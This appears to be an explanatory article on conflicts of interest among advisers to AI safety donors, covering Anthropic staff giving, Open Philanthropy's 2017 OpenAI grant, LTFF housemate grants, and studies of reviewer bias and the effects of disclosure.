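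Employees also know things that outside advisers don't, such as which safety research their company uses and which it ignores. Leif Wenar, a philosopher who has harshly criticised effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about staff spending their money on improving their own industry, because they know it best.

### When donors have a stake in what a watchdog finds

The conflict is strongest for charities that check AI companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version and is married to Anthropic's president, has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for those reviewers. A reviewer who owns no shares in Anthropic could then still depend on donations from people who do.

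Charities differ in how they deal with this. Transformer reported these policies in March 2026:

| Charity | Gifts from AI companies | Gifts from company staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, which tests AI models | Refuses | Refuses executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions; says it has usually been stricter in practice |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Refuses companies that build or deploy the most advanced AI | Refuses for now |
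| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts | Not reported |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Not reported | No published conflict-of-interest policy on these gifts |

Anthropic's match makes it harder to distinguish employees' gifts from the company's. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 million in shares and the company adds $3 million, three-quarters of the money comes from the company. A charity that accepts gifts from staff but not from their employer would have to decide whether to take the match.

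The separate company fund, to which Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares, could exclude some campaign groups by rule. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. If that also rules out charities that lobby, the fund couldn't support groups that press Congress for a pause or groups that press for weaker rules. A company has good reasons to keep a charitable fund out of politics, so the rule isn't evidence of bias.

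### How much is documented?

This reporting documents the investments, the pledges, some of the donations, and the restrictions at OpenAI that Kokotajlo gave up money to escape, but no case of a recommender changing a verdict on a charity because of shares or a salary.

Karnofsky's case comes closest to showing an effect. He has argued for safety work that helps companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics told Transformer's readers to see this as motivated reasoning. The opinion is convenient for someone at Anthropic, but it is also common among people who think a pause has no chance of happening. Knowing what he thought before he had any tie to the company would help distinguish these explanations, as would knowing whether people change their minds after they leave AI companies or sell their shares. Coxon's resignation can't settle the question, because opinions he already held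 may have led him to leave.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A recommender with this kind of tie could tell readers most of what they need in four or five sentences. They could name their employer, including a recent one or a partner's, and say whether any agreement limits what they may say about it. They could then list which companies' shares they hold and roughly how much those shares matter to their finances. An exact figure would be intrusive, but "about half my savings" is far more informative than "some equity". They should also say whether they have pledged the shares to charity, since a donor who will keep none of the money may still want the shares to rise so that there is more to give away.

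Readers also need to know about a recommender's fundraising. Without naming any donors, a recommender could say that their charity is asking Anthropic staff for $2 million this year, a third of its budget. Transformer's article similarly notes each of its publisher's financial ties next to the name of the funder concerned, although Transformer had to add the note about Longview Philanthropy after publication.

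Because this tie can affect a whole class of charities, the recommender should also say whether they considered groups that campaign for a pause or strict rules. Readers can then check a judgment such as "I looked at two and thought their plans were weak", or look elsewhere if the recommender says "I don't cover campaign groups". Recommenders will need to update these disclosures fairly soon, because most restrictions on selling Anthropic shares end by about mid-May 2027. A disclosure from December 2026 may be wrong about both the shares and the fundraising by that summer.

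## Which ties have drawn public criticism, and what followed?

Two grants have drawn detailed public discussion over personal ties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI while its own head was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher. In 2019 an LTFF manager recommended $23,000 for someone living with him. These ties might have affected the decisions, but nobody has shown that either did.

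In both cases the recommenders had published the ties themselves. Readers can't criticise ties they don't know about, so these may not be the worst conflicts in the field.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research lab, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give the lab $10 million a year for three years as general support. Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this proposal because it expected the partnership to do more good than the money.

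Two sentences near the end of the announcement described relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Readers of the grant page could therefore learn about the ties, but not what the foundation had done about them. The page doesn't name the grant's investigator or explain Karnofsky's part in the decision. He can hardly have stayed out of it, because the plan depended on his time. The page also doesn't show whether the foundation asked Amodei and Christiano for their opinion of their own employer.

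Part of the foundation's case was that it wanted to work closely with an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". If those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI researchers had helped the foundation conclude that OpenAI was one of the two best fits. The foundation also said the "informal relationships" between the two staffs would help them communicate.

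Outsiders disputed the list of two within weeks. A commenter on a critical blog post pointed out that Facebook's AI lab also had human-level intelligence as its stated goal, and thought Google Brain, and probably Microsoft and Baidu, belonged on the list. Advisers from elsewhere might have given the foundation a longer list, but this probably wouldn't have changed the result, because a research division of Facebook or Google had no board seat to offer the foundation. DeepMind also belonged to Google, so OpenAI was the obvious partner.

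### Hoffman's objection to the board seat

Benjamin Hoffman's April 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that if OpenAI's research was on the path to superhuman AI, the lab made a dangerous race with DeepMind more likely, and that otherwise it drew money and attention away from groups working on the long-term problem. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two other safety groups combined, and the board seat would take up a good part of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

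Several commenters doubted that OpenAI had contributed much to any AI race. One blamed DeepMind's AlphaGo instead, arguing that its win over a Korean Go champion had alarmed governments across East Asia far more than a new lab in San Francisco could.

In a second post that month, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) disputed some people's claim that the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman argued that an organisation that rich had little need for the money, so it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was the foundation's endorsement.

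He was mainly worried that people choosing where to give a year or so later would see OpenAI among the foundation's AI safety grants and take that as a recommendation. If the foundation also funded most of the other safety groups and hadn't criticised OpenAI in public, those donors would take it as a consensus.

Commenters suggested more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat to have an excuse to refuse other organisations. Its backers had promised $1 billion but perhaps not yet paid it, in which case $30 million was a large share of the available cash. The three years might also have been a trial, with more money to come if it went well. Hoffman answered that if the grant did expand OpenAI, it expanded a lab he thought was increasing the danger. He also preferred to judge the foundation by its stated reasons, and it had said that the case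 for the grant depended on the partnership.

Neither post mentions Karnofsky's engagement or the shared house. The foundation had disclosed existing ties, but Hoffman objected to a new one that the grant would create. That tie mattered to donors too, because Karnofsky would find it harder to criticise OpenAI in public while he sat on its board.

People on both sides of the argument had ties of their own. One of the grant's defenders began by disclosing a friendship with the person described as "the strongest link" between the two organisations. Hoffman mentioned that Christiano was a former housemate. Hoffman's ties evidently didn't stop him from attacking the grant, the lab and the foundation, but he called Christiano one of the most careful AI safety thinkers he knew.

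### Later criticism of the family tie

The engagement drew more criticism after Dario and Daniela Amodei both became vice-presidents at OpenAI and then left to found Anthropic in 2021. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter found it very problematic that the appointments at OpenAI came after the grant. A participant in another discussion compared OpenAI to companies that try to win over regulators by paying the regulators' relatives.

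The forum commenter was confident that Karnofsky had sincerely expected the grant to do good, but worried about self-deception, because a small bias can settle a decision unnoticed when a reasonable person could go either way. Another reader admitted that they would have been highly suspicious of the grant if they hadn't trusted Karnofsky and the foundation so much. The commenter replied that no one's judgement could be trusted with a conflict that severe in a decision that important.

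Someone else declined to judge the grant but thought it had set a bad example. They wanted the foundation to avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that outsiders wouldn't need to work out how fishy each case was. They also noted that nothing in the published account suggested Karnofsky or the two advisers had stayed out of the decision. The disclosure was accurate but short enough to misread. One participant in the same thread had assumed that everyone involved worked for Open Philanthropy, and someone had to explain that Amodei and Christiano worked for the recipient.

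The evidence does not fully support the comparison with regulators. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI promoted the Amodeis because of the grant, and it had ordinary reasons to promote two people who went on to run one of the world's leading AI companies. Daniela Amodei also knew Karnofsky years before OpenAI existed. Moskovitz has thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for the meeting where Moskovitz and Tuna first got to know him. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit without shares, so nobody in the house could have expected the grant to make them rich the way Anthropic later did.

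Karnofsky lived with two people who had chosen to work at OpenAI, one of whom was about to become his brother-in-law. He presumably heard a great deal about the lab from people who liked it, and much less about its faults from people who had turned it down. The more plausible concern is that this could have affected his opinion, even if he never thought about anybody's career. Living with them would also have given him much better information about OpenAI than most funders had.

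### Why the outcome can't settle it

People still disagree about what the grant achieved. If it had clearly been a mistake, critics would have a better case that something had impaired the foundation's judgement.

One defender, who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the money. They thought it would most likely have raised its next round sooner or received more from its original backers. They hoped Karnofsky's involvement had slowed things down.

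A critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With these invented numbers, the $30 million grant pays for 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But a lab that could already afford 1,000 draws would almost certainly get a breakthrough without the grant, as the critic more or less acknowledged. The grant's importance therefore depends on how much of the promised $1 billion OpenAI could have used, which commenters on Hoffman's post had also wondered about.

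The benefits of the board seat are even harder to check. The same defender said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but wasn't sure what else they could legally share. Another commenter recalled a foundation staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. This may be true, but donors have the claim only second-hand and without details. The foundation had planned informal annual reviews and a more thorough one after three years to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference, but it did not promise to publish them.

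### What changed for Karnofsky and the foundation

Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures. The OpenAI disclosure was one of the few that stayed online. Open Philanthropy did not mention the OpenAI dispute when it explained the change, so there is no evidence that the criticism caused it. A forum commenter later observed that readers might never hear about a similar tie under the new policy.

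Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to launch Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. His links to OpenAI staff hadn't kept him off the board in 2017. This is normal, since a board's conflict rules exist to protect the organisation from divided loyalties, and directors who favour it too much aren't usually the problem. Donors worry that a recommender may favour the recipient too much, and they can't expect the recipient's own rules to deal with that.

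Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Some observers guessed that Karnofsky had endorsed her as his replacement. Toner had also helped choose the LTFF's grants in 2019.

Karnofsky kept writing about AI companies, and readers asked how his marriage affected what he wrote. In one post he had not stated that his wife owned a significant stake in Anthropic, because he expected readers to assume it. After the criticism he added that stake and her OpenAI shares to the post, and agreed he should have mentioned the OpenAI shares from the start. He declined to give the amounts. In another comment he said she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity and none of her OpenAI shares, and that the pledge was not legally binding.

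Karnofsky also objected to some of the conclusions people drew from his marriage to Daniela, such as that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue or think a particular person should take a job there. He called this reasoning unreliable and said it had been wrong in more than one case. He apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict, and said he hadn't meant to claim that it wasn't affecting his views.

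Both statements can be true. Karnofsky's marriage is a reason for readers to check his arguments about Anthropic more carefully, but they can't infer his views from it, and he knows better than they do when they have guessed wrong. However, he can't easily tell how much his views would differ if he had married someone else.

While he was exploring whether to help develop safety standards for AI companies, he wrote that because of the conflict he might have to limit himself to advice without formal powers, or might decide not to do the work at all. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the marriage if the other person might not know about it.

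Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy partly because he thought it would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his role in its funding decisions, especially given whom he was married to. A commenter found the conflict, if anything, more alarming in his next job, where he might influence national policy. Karnofsky wrote that he had no authority over grants in that job and that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him. He added that most of what he argued for would probably lower the value of the shares, but he didn't expect these points to reassure everyone.

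Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic. The encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky* cites a Fortune report on the appointment whose headline identified him only as the husband of the company's president. His previous move had already ended the problem of a grantmaker having a stake in one of the labs, but working for Anthropic made the tie much easier for readers to see.

### The LTFF's August 2019 round

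The second case involved far less money but a closer look at one person's merits. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reported 13 grants worth $439,197 in its August round. One manager wrote up four of them, and disclosed a personal tie to the recipient in three:

| Grant | Tie the manager disclosed | Outside opinion in the write-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $23,000 for a year of learning technical skills useful for AI safety | The recipient was living with him and doing odd jobs for him | Notes from Oliver Habryka, another fund manager |
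| $10,000 for a company that makes note-taking software | The chief executive was a friend, and for a few months had been a housemate | A published review of the product, and a researcher's claim about the method behind it |
| $20,000 for a physics student's independent research | Friends since university | A MIRI researcher's recommendation |
| $30,000 for independent AI safety research | None | An internship offer from MIRI |

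The three grants with ties totalled $53,000, about 12% of the money in the round. The $23,000 grant was the most exposed to bias. Its recipient had no single project, and the manager admitted he wasn't yet clear what the recipient would work on. He recommended the grant because he thought the recipient was smart, productive and altruistic, and would do more good this way than by finishing a degree or taking a full-time job. These are judgements of character, and a housemate may make them too generously despite having observed the person closely.

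According to the disclosure, the living arrangement lasted about six weeks and was part of the recipient's plan to meet people in the effective altruism community and help out where he could. One possible project for the year was to work as an unpaid assistant to a busy, productive person in the community. Nothing in the report suggests that the manager would be that person, but the recipient had already been doing odd jobs for him, so it would have been worth adding a sentence to rule this out.

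### How much did the second assessment add?

The manager included Habryka's notes to compensate for the tie. Habryka had also met the recipient and had a broadly positive impression of him. He cited the recipient's success in mathematics competitions, which he considered one of the best predictors of later progress on AI safety. He also cited the recipient's work for two summer programmes, where the recipient had helped select strong participants and suggested changes to the teaching.

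Some of this was better evidence than the manager's own opinion, because competition results don't depend on who the recipient lives with. But Habryka worked with the manager and knew the recipient through the same community, so his opinion was only partly independent. It is unclear from the report whether he wrote the notes before the fund decided or afterwards for readers.

The notes contain no criticism. Elsewhere in the report, Habryka warned that he had many criticisms of almost every project the fund supported. He also gave little weight to about 60 testimonials for a productivity coach because none mentioned anything negative, and an unbiased sample would have included some complaints. By that standard, readers shouldn't give much weight to a purely favourable note about a colleague's housemate either. It would have helped if Habryka had added his biggest doubt about the grant, as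 he did for many of the grants he wrote up himself.

The physics student's grant had a better safeguard because people other than his friend would eventually judge the work. He planned to publish a paper that MIRI researchers would evaluate. The fund had also received an earlier recommendation from a MIRI researcher, who was outside the fund.

### What donors and readers asked

Below the report, a reader asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest. Habryka replied that managers listed their own possible conflicts, and any they suspected a colleague of having, in a shared spreadsheet, and the others then considered a recusal. Any manager could veto any grant, so he was confident the fund would not make a grant if one of them thought a colleague had a strong conflict.

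Another reader thanked Habryka and said the answer addressed some concerns he'd had after reading the recommendations. He said it also helped him decide how much to trust the fund and how willing he was to donate, and he wished the report had included it. Habryka replied that he had felt awkward about emphasising such an informal procedure and expected to have a more formal policy by the next round. The draft policy came in February 2020, about half a year after the grants.

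A third reader noticed that most people who had received grants for independent AI safety research in the past two rounds had little or no online presence, a pattern the disclosures didn't cover. The reader would have chosen people who wrote useful posts and comments about the subject, and listed five possible explanations for the difference, including that managers were more receptive to people they met in person.

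Habryka thought the main reason was that active online writers rarely applied. But he added that some of the grants had resulted from the other manager's extensive networking among people interested in the field. If so, personal contact helped determine who applied, and no rule about voting would change that. The manager may have found good applicants the fund would otherwise have missed, but he would also have known many of the people he later had to judge.

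One of the reader's five favourites was Hubinger, who helped choose the fund's grants in 2021. Another replied that he had applied once, without much effort, and the fund had turned him down. He was about to make a serious application but still had no references, because he didn't know many people in the research community.

### The donor survey and the promise of stricter rules

EA Funds surveyed donors in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report summarised the results. Donors rated how likely they were to recommend the fund to a friend or colleague on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.5, which the report called relatively low. Some donors wanted to know how the fund dealt with conflicts of interest. EA Funds responded that it was developing a policy and intended to have stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances.

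The score itself is poor evidence about conflicts. Some donors were satisfied with the fund but gave it a low score because their friends had no interest in the long-term future. Others were surprised by how many grants went to AI risk, or would have preferred grants to established institutions. The report shows that some of the fund's own donors, and not just commenters, raised the concern with the fund, but it doesn't give the number of people who answered or the share who raised conflicts.

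The same report contains two recusal notes. Adam Gleave stayed out of the discussion and vote on a $75,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a graduate student. Asya Bergal did the same for a $75,000 grant to AI Impacts, a research group she worked for as a contractor. Together these grants made up 38% of the $394,200 in the round. Both managers were new, and the fund had chosen them for their strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, so their ties to two of its largest recipients aren't surprising.

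These notes improved on 2019, since readers could see that somebody had stepped aside. But both notes concerned jobs, the easiest ties to identify, and donors had been promised stricter rules about acquaintances. Those rules arrived with the beta policy in 2022. By then, a manager in the same position as the one in 2019 would very likely have recused himself, but donors might not have learned that one of the applicants was his housemate.

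The manager who had disclosed the three ties left the fund in early 2020. The fund gave no reason, and its reports do not link his departure to the grants or the questions about them.

Nobody showed that living together changed the decision on the $23,000 grant. To find out, the fund would have needed an opinion from someone who didn't know the recipient, or a comparison with similar applicants it rejected, and it published neither. A report on what the recipient did with the year would also have been useful, although one result would have been weak evidence of the manager's judgement. Habryka wrote after the round that he wanted to spend less time on write-ups and more on following up with past recipients, which he now thought was more important than he had realised.

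## What do studies of reviewers, advisers and analysts show about ties?

Nobody has measured how ties affect AI safety recommendations, and a single disputed grant or a list with 11 tied entries is too little evidence to tell. Science funders and stock analysts have made thousands of comparable decisions, and researchers can check the outcomes of many of them to partly separate favouritism from good judgement. Psychologists have also run experiments on what happens when an adviser discloses a conflict.

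### Reviewers judging work close to their own

Committees of working scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) examined whether these reviewers favour applicants whose work is close to their own, and whether they judge such applicants more accurately.

Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Reviewers are more likely to cite good scientists, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would not separate favouritism from merit. Permanent committee members serve for four years and do most of the initial assessments, while temporary members are similar scientists with less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same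 number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. Their records looked almost identical, so any difference in their success was probably due to the related reviewers' influence.

Li also had to find out how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply to the NIH with nearly finished work and publish it whether or not they get the money. So Li matched the wording of each application to papers the same scientist published around the time of the review, too early for a grant to have affected them, and counted how often other scientists later cited those papers.

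An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covered 93,558 applications. One extra related permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Roughly 0.5 points of this was bias, meaning applicants gained it regardless of the quality of their work. Without the extra reviewer, an applicant would have needed a modest improvement in quality, about a quarter of a standard deviation, to gain as much.

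The same reviewers also helped committees choose better applications. Funding decisions responded over 50% more strongly to quality when an applicant was related to a permanent member. In the published version, an extra related reviewer raised the best quarter of applications' chances of funding by nearly 2 percentage points and had no clear effect on the worst quarter's chances.

Li then simulated what the committees would have funded if they had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The committees were biased, but removing their bias along with their knowledge would have made the grants slightly worse. The published article is slightly more cautious than the draft, and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

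Li's finding gives some support to Habryka's view that funds lose good judgement when the people closest to a project step aside. But NIH rules already kept an applicant's co-authors, mentors and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote, so Li measured the effect of shared research interests after most personal ties had been excluded. The equivalent in AI safety would be an interpretability researcher assessing an interpretability group run by strangers. The study does not show that someone with a personal tie to the group, such as a housemate of one of its researchers, would judge it well.

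The results may also not apply to newcomers, who make up much of the AI safety field. For scientists who had never led an NIH-funded project, the estimates were too noisy to show whether related reviewers had any effect. Citation counts don't measure the loss of people who are discouraged from applying. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worried that a "clubby" field could put off people from minority backgrounds or rural institutions before they applied.

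### Swedish applicants who knew someone on the committee

The best-known evidence on personal ties comes from a much smaller study. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council at first refused to release its reviewers' scores, and the researchers got them by going to court under Sweden's freedom of information law.

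Reviewers had rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold predicted these ratings from the applicant's publications, gender, field, education and several other factors. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants without one who had the same gender and publication record. To make up the difference, an applicant without a tie would have needed the equivalent of about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*.

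The council did not let reviewers score applicants they had ties to. The extra points came from the other committee members, who supposedly had no conflict. Wennerås and Wold thought these members were making up for the missing score. If so, a fund can bar a manager from voting and still favour the manager's friends, as Larks feared when arguing for a stricter form of recusal.

Applicants with ties may have earned their higher ratings. They had published more on average, and they may also have been better in ways that publication counts miss, for instance because they had trained in stronger laboratories. The statistical model explained slightly less than half of the variation in ratings, so unmeasured differences like these could account for the apparent effect of ties. The estimate also depends on only about 14 people, since 12% of the women and 13% of the men had a tie.

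*Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten, 2008) repeated the analysis on later applications to the same council, adjusting for differences between committees and for how often scientists in each field cite one another. Women now scored 10% higher than comparable men, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still got a 15% bonus. Finding the tie effect twice makes it more believable, although both samples came from one council in one small country.

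Both studies relied on reviewers to declare their conflicts. If a reviewer didn't declare a friendship with an applicant, the researchers counted that applicant as having no tie. Any favour shown to such applicants would have narrowed the measured gap, so the real bonus could have been larger.

### Do reviewers favour people who think like them?

Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied looser connections in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, using reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is sound. They counted the steps between each reviewer and the authors in a network linking scientists who had written papers together. Reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were.

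The preference extended well beyond friends. Reviewers moderately distant from the authors were more favorable than very distant ones, although neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues attributed much of the effect to disagreements between schools of thought, and concluded that a journal could not remove it just by excluding the closest reviewers. AI safety also has schools of thought, for instance on whether to campaign for a pause, and no conflict-of-interest form covers them.

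Closeness can also make a reviewer harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own area of expertise, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li's result. Li's related reviewers had already cited the applicant, so they had probably found the work useful, while evaluators who only share a field with an applicant may not have.

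### How far grant review resembles donation advice

The Swedish studies come closest to AI safety donors' situation because they cover personal ties, but there is no good reason to expect the same 15% bonus. AI safety recommenders often have less to go on than the Swedish reviewers, who could look up an applicant's papers. This probably gives friendship more influence, but also makes inside knowledge more valuable. Many donation lists also have a single author, whereas up to five people scored each applicant in Wennerås and Wold's study.

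Li also found that committees differed greatly in their ability to pick good research. For the median committee, one standard deviation more quality raised an application's chance of funding by 6.3%. For a committee three-quarters of the way up the ranking, it raised the chance by 13.3%, and in the worst quarter to third, better applications were less likely to succeed. Ignoring related reviewers lowered the median from 6.3% to 4.7%. In this setting, the quality of the judge mattered considerably more than the judge's connections to the applicants. The same might be true of AI safety recommenders, but donors can't look up who has judged well in the past because nobody keeps such records.

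A fund would struggle to repeat any of these studies on its own grants. Suppose one in ten applicants knows a manager, and the fund backs 30% of them but only 20% of equally good strangers. A researcher would need about 1,800 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting this fairly large bias. Even at its busiest reported pace, the Long-Term Future Fund would have taken about two years to receive that many. The researcher would also need to establish that the applicants were equally good. Li could use citations for this, but much AI safety work, such as lobbying or running workshops, doesn't produce papers.

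### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Disclosure protects donors only if they correct for the tie by roughly the right amount and disclosing it doesn't make the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advice got worse after disclosure, and the people who received it didn't adequately correct for the tie.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or listeners. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Listeners read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Everyone did this for six jars, with no feedback on the first three.

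Listeners in all three groups earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers earned more in one group when the listener guessed accurately, and in the other two when the listener guessed high. In one of those two groups, listeners could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type directly under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What earned the adviser more money | Did the listener know? | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own estimate |
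| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that advisers with a conflict exaggerated more than twice as much when the listener knew about it. Listeners who knew would have had to take about $4 more off the advice just to cancel out the extra exaggeration, and they didn't take off enough. They earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't, and their advisers earned more.

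The researchers had expected this for two reasons. Advisers might exaggerate to offset the suspicion they expected (strategic exaggeration), and they might feel freer to mislead someone who had been given fair warning (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations. Participants thought it less unethical to give misleading advice after a disclosure, which was strong evidence for moral licensing. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was less consistent. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down so that listeners wouldn't dismiss it.

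The 2011 paper also replaced the coins with house prices in Pittsburgh. Listeners tried to guess a house's selling price, and advisers saw what similar houses nearby had sold for. Again, listeners earned less when they knew about the conflict.

Even a precise warning may not help much. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to make them answer too high, while others read that the person wanted them to answer too low, that the suggestion was random, or that its source might have had some motive. The suggestions pulled their answers strongly in both directions, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

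### Why a disclosure can make advice harder to refuse

People who distrust an adviser may still follow the advice to avoid an awkward moment. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this by asking people to choose between two prize draws, each decided by a die roll. One was worth more than twice as much as the other, and about 92% of people in a pilot preferred it. Some advisers would get a prize draw of their own only if the person they advised picked the worse draw.

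Among people whose adviser recommended the worse option, 52% took it when they didn't know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Turning down an adviser who has just admitted to a conflict can sound like accusing them of dishonesty.

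The effect shrank when people heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser and the adviser didn't know they had been told. It also shrank when people could choose in private or had time to think first. The finding is therefore less worrying for someone who reads a donation list at home, since the list's author will never know whether they gave. It matters more for a wealthy donor who discusses a charity over dinner with a recommender on its board, or for an AI company employee who asks a colleague for advice.

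### When does disclosure work better?

Later experiments had more mixed results. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, one suggested that disclosure may work better when people can punish biased advisers, and another that listeners may learn to correct properly for bias after many rounds of feedback. Participants in the 2011 paper gave conflicted advice less weight if they also saw advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to happen only when they saw both at the same time, both were accurately labeled, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

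Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory results are mixed, but argue that the positive ones are often poor evidence about real life. They say disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The objection is reasonable, since most biased advisers believe what they say. But Cain also led the coin-jar study, so he is not a neutral judge of experiments that contradict it.

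*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) used the coin jars again, but in a market where advisers had to think about their reputations, as real advisers usually do. The original experiment left this out, which was an obvious weakness. Deck and Tracy still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

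Disclosure can also help by giving people a reason to avoid conflicts in the first place. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure rules, such as those on health and safety, have worked, it was more often because the disclosing organisations changed their behaviour than because the public did. An AI safety recommender can't easily end a friendship, but can turn down a board seat or a fee. Lightcone gave up its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to avoid looking conflicted, and it would have had less reason to do so if the fees had been secret.

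### What the experiments can't tell donors

The coin-jar advisers knew they were misleading a stranger for money, but a recommender who praises a friend's charity usually means it and has no obvious reason to praise it more strongly after disclosing the friendship. Strategic exaggeration therefore seems a less likely problem for donors than moral licensing. An author who has declared a conflict may feel that they have done their duty and look less hard for reasons to doubt the charity. Nobody has tested this on people who write donation advice.

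The findings about listeners probably carry over better, because estimating how much a tie has affected advice is hard in any field. The coin-jar listeners had an easier task than donors to AI safety charities do. They knew which way the incentive pointed, and from the fourth jar on they learned the true value at the end of each round. Donors may never find out what their money achieved, so they may not be able to learn from experience how much to correct for a tie.

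Some readers will mistakenly trust a recommender more because of a disclosure. Disclosing a tie makes the recommender seem honest, and a close connection can make them seem expert. Cain notes that many people accept that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. Someone who has read the same blogger for ten years may feel much the same way about that blogger.

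These findings don't justify hiding ties. The experiments compared listeners who were told about an existing conflict with listeners who weren't, and measured how much money people made. Readers who know about a tie can look for another opinion or decide not to give to the charity, and most of the experiments didn't allow for such choices.

### Analysts whose banks had sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank, called the underwriter, organises the sale. The same bank often employs analysts who advise investors on whether to buy those shares. These analysts should know more than their rivals because the bank has examined the company closely, but they also have a strong reason to be positive, since a harsh report could lose the bank a client. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid banks $323 million in underwriting fees over the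 previous 15 years. Less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares.

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) compared shares in newly listed companies that underwriters' analysts recommended with those that other analysts recommended. The underwriters' choices did worse before the recommendation, when it was made and afterwards. Investors reacted less enthusiastically to the underwriters' recommendations, so they had noticed some of the bias, but the shares' worse performance afterwards showed that they hadn't allowed for all of it.

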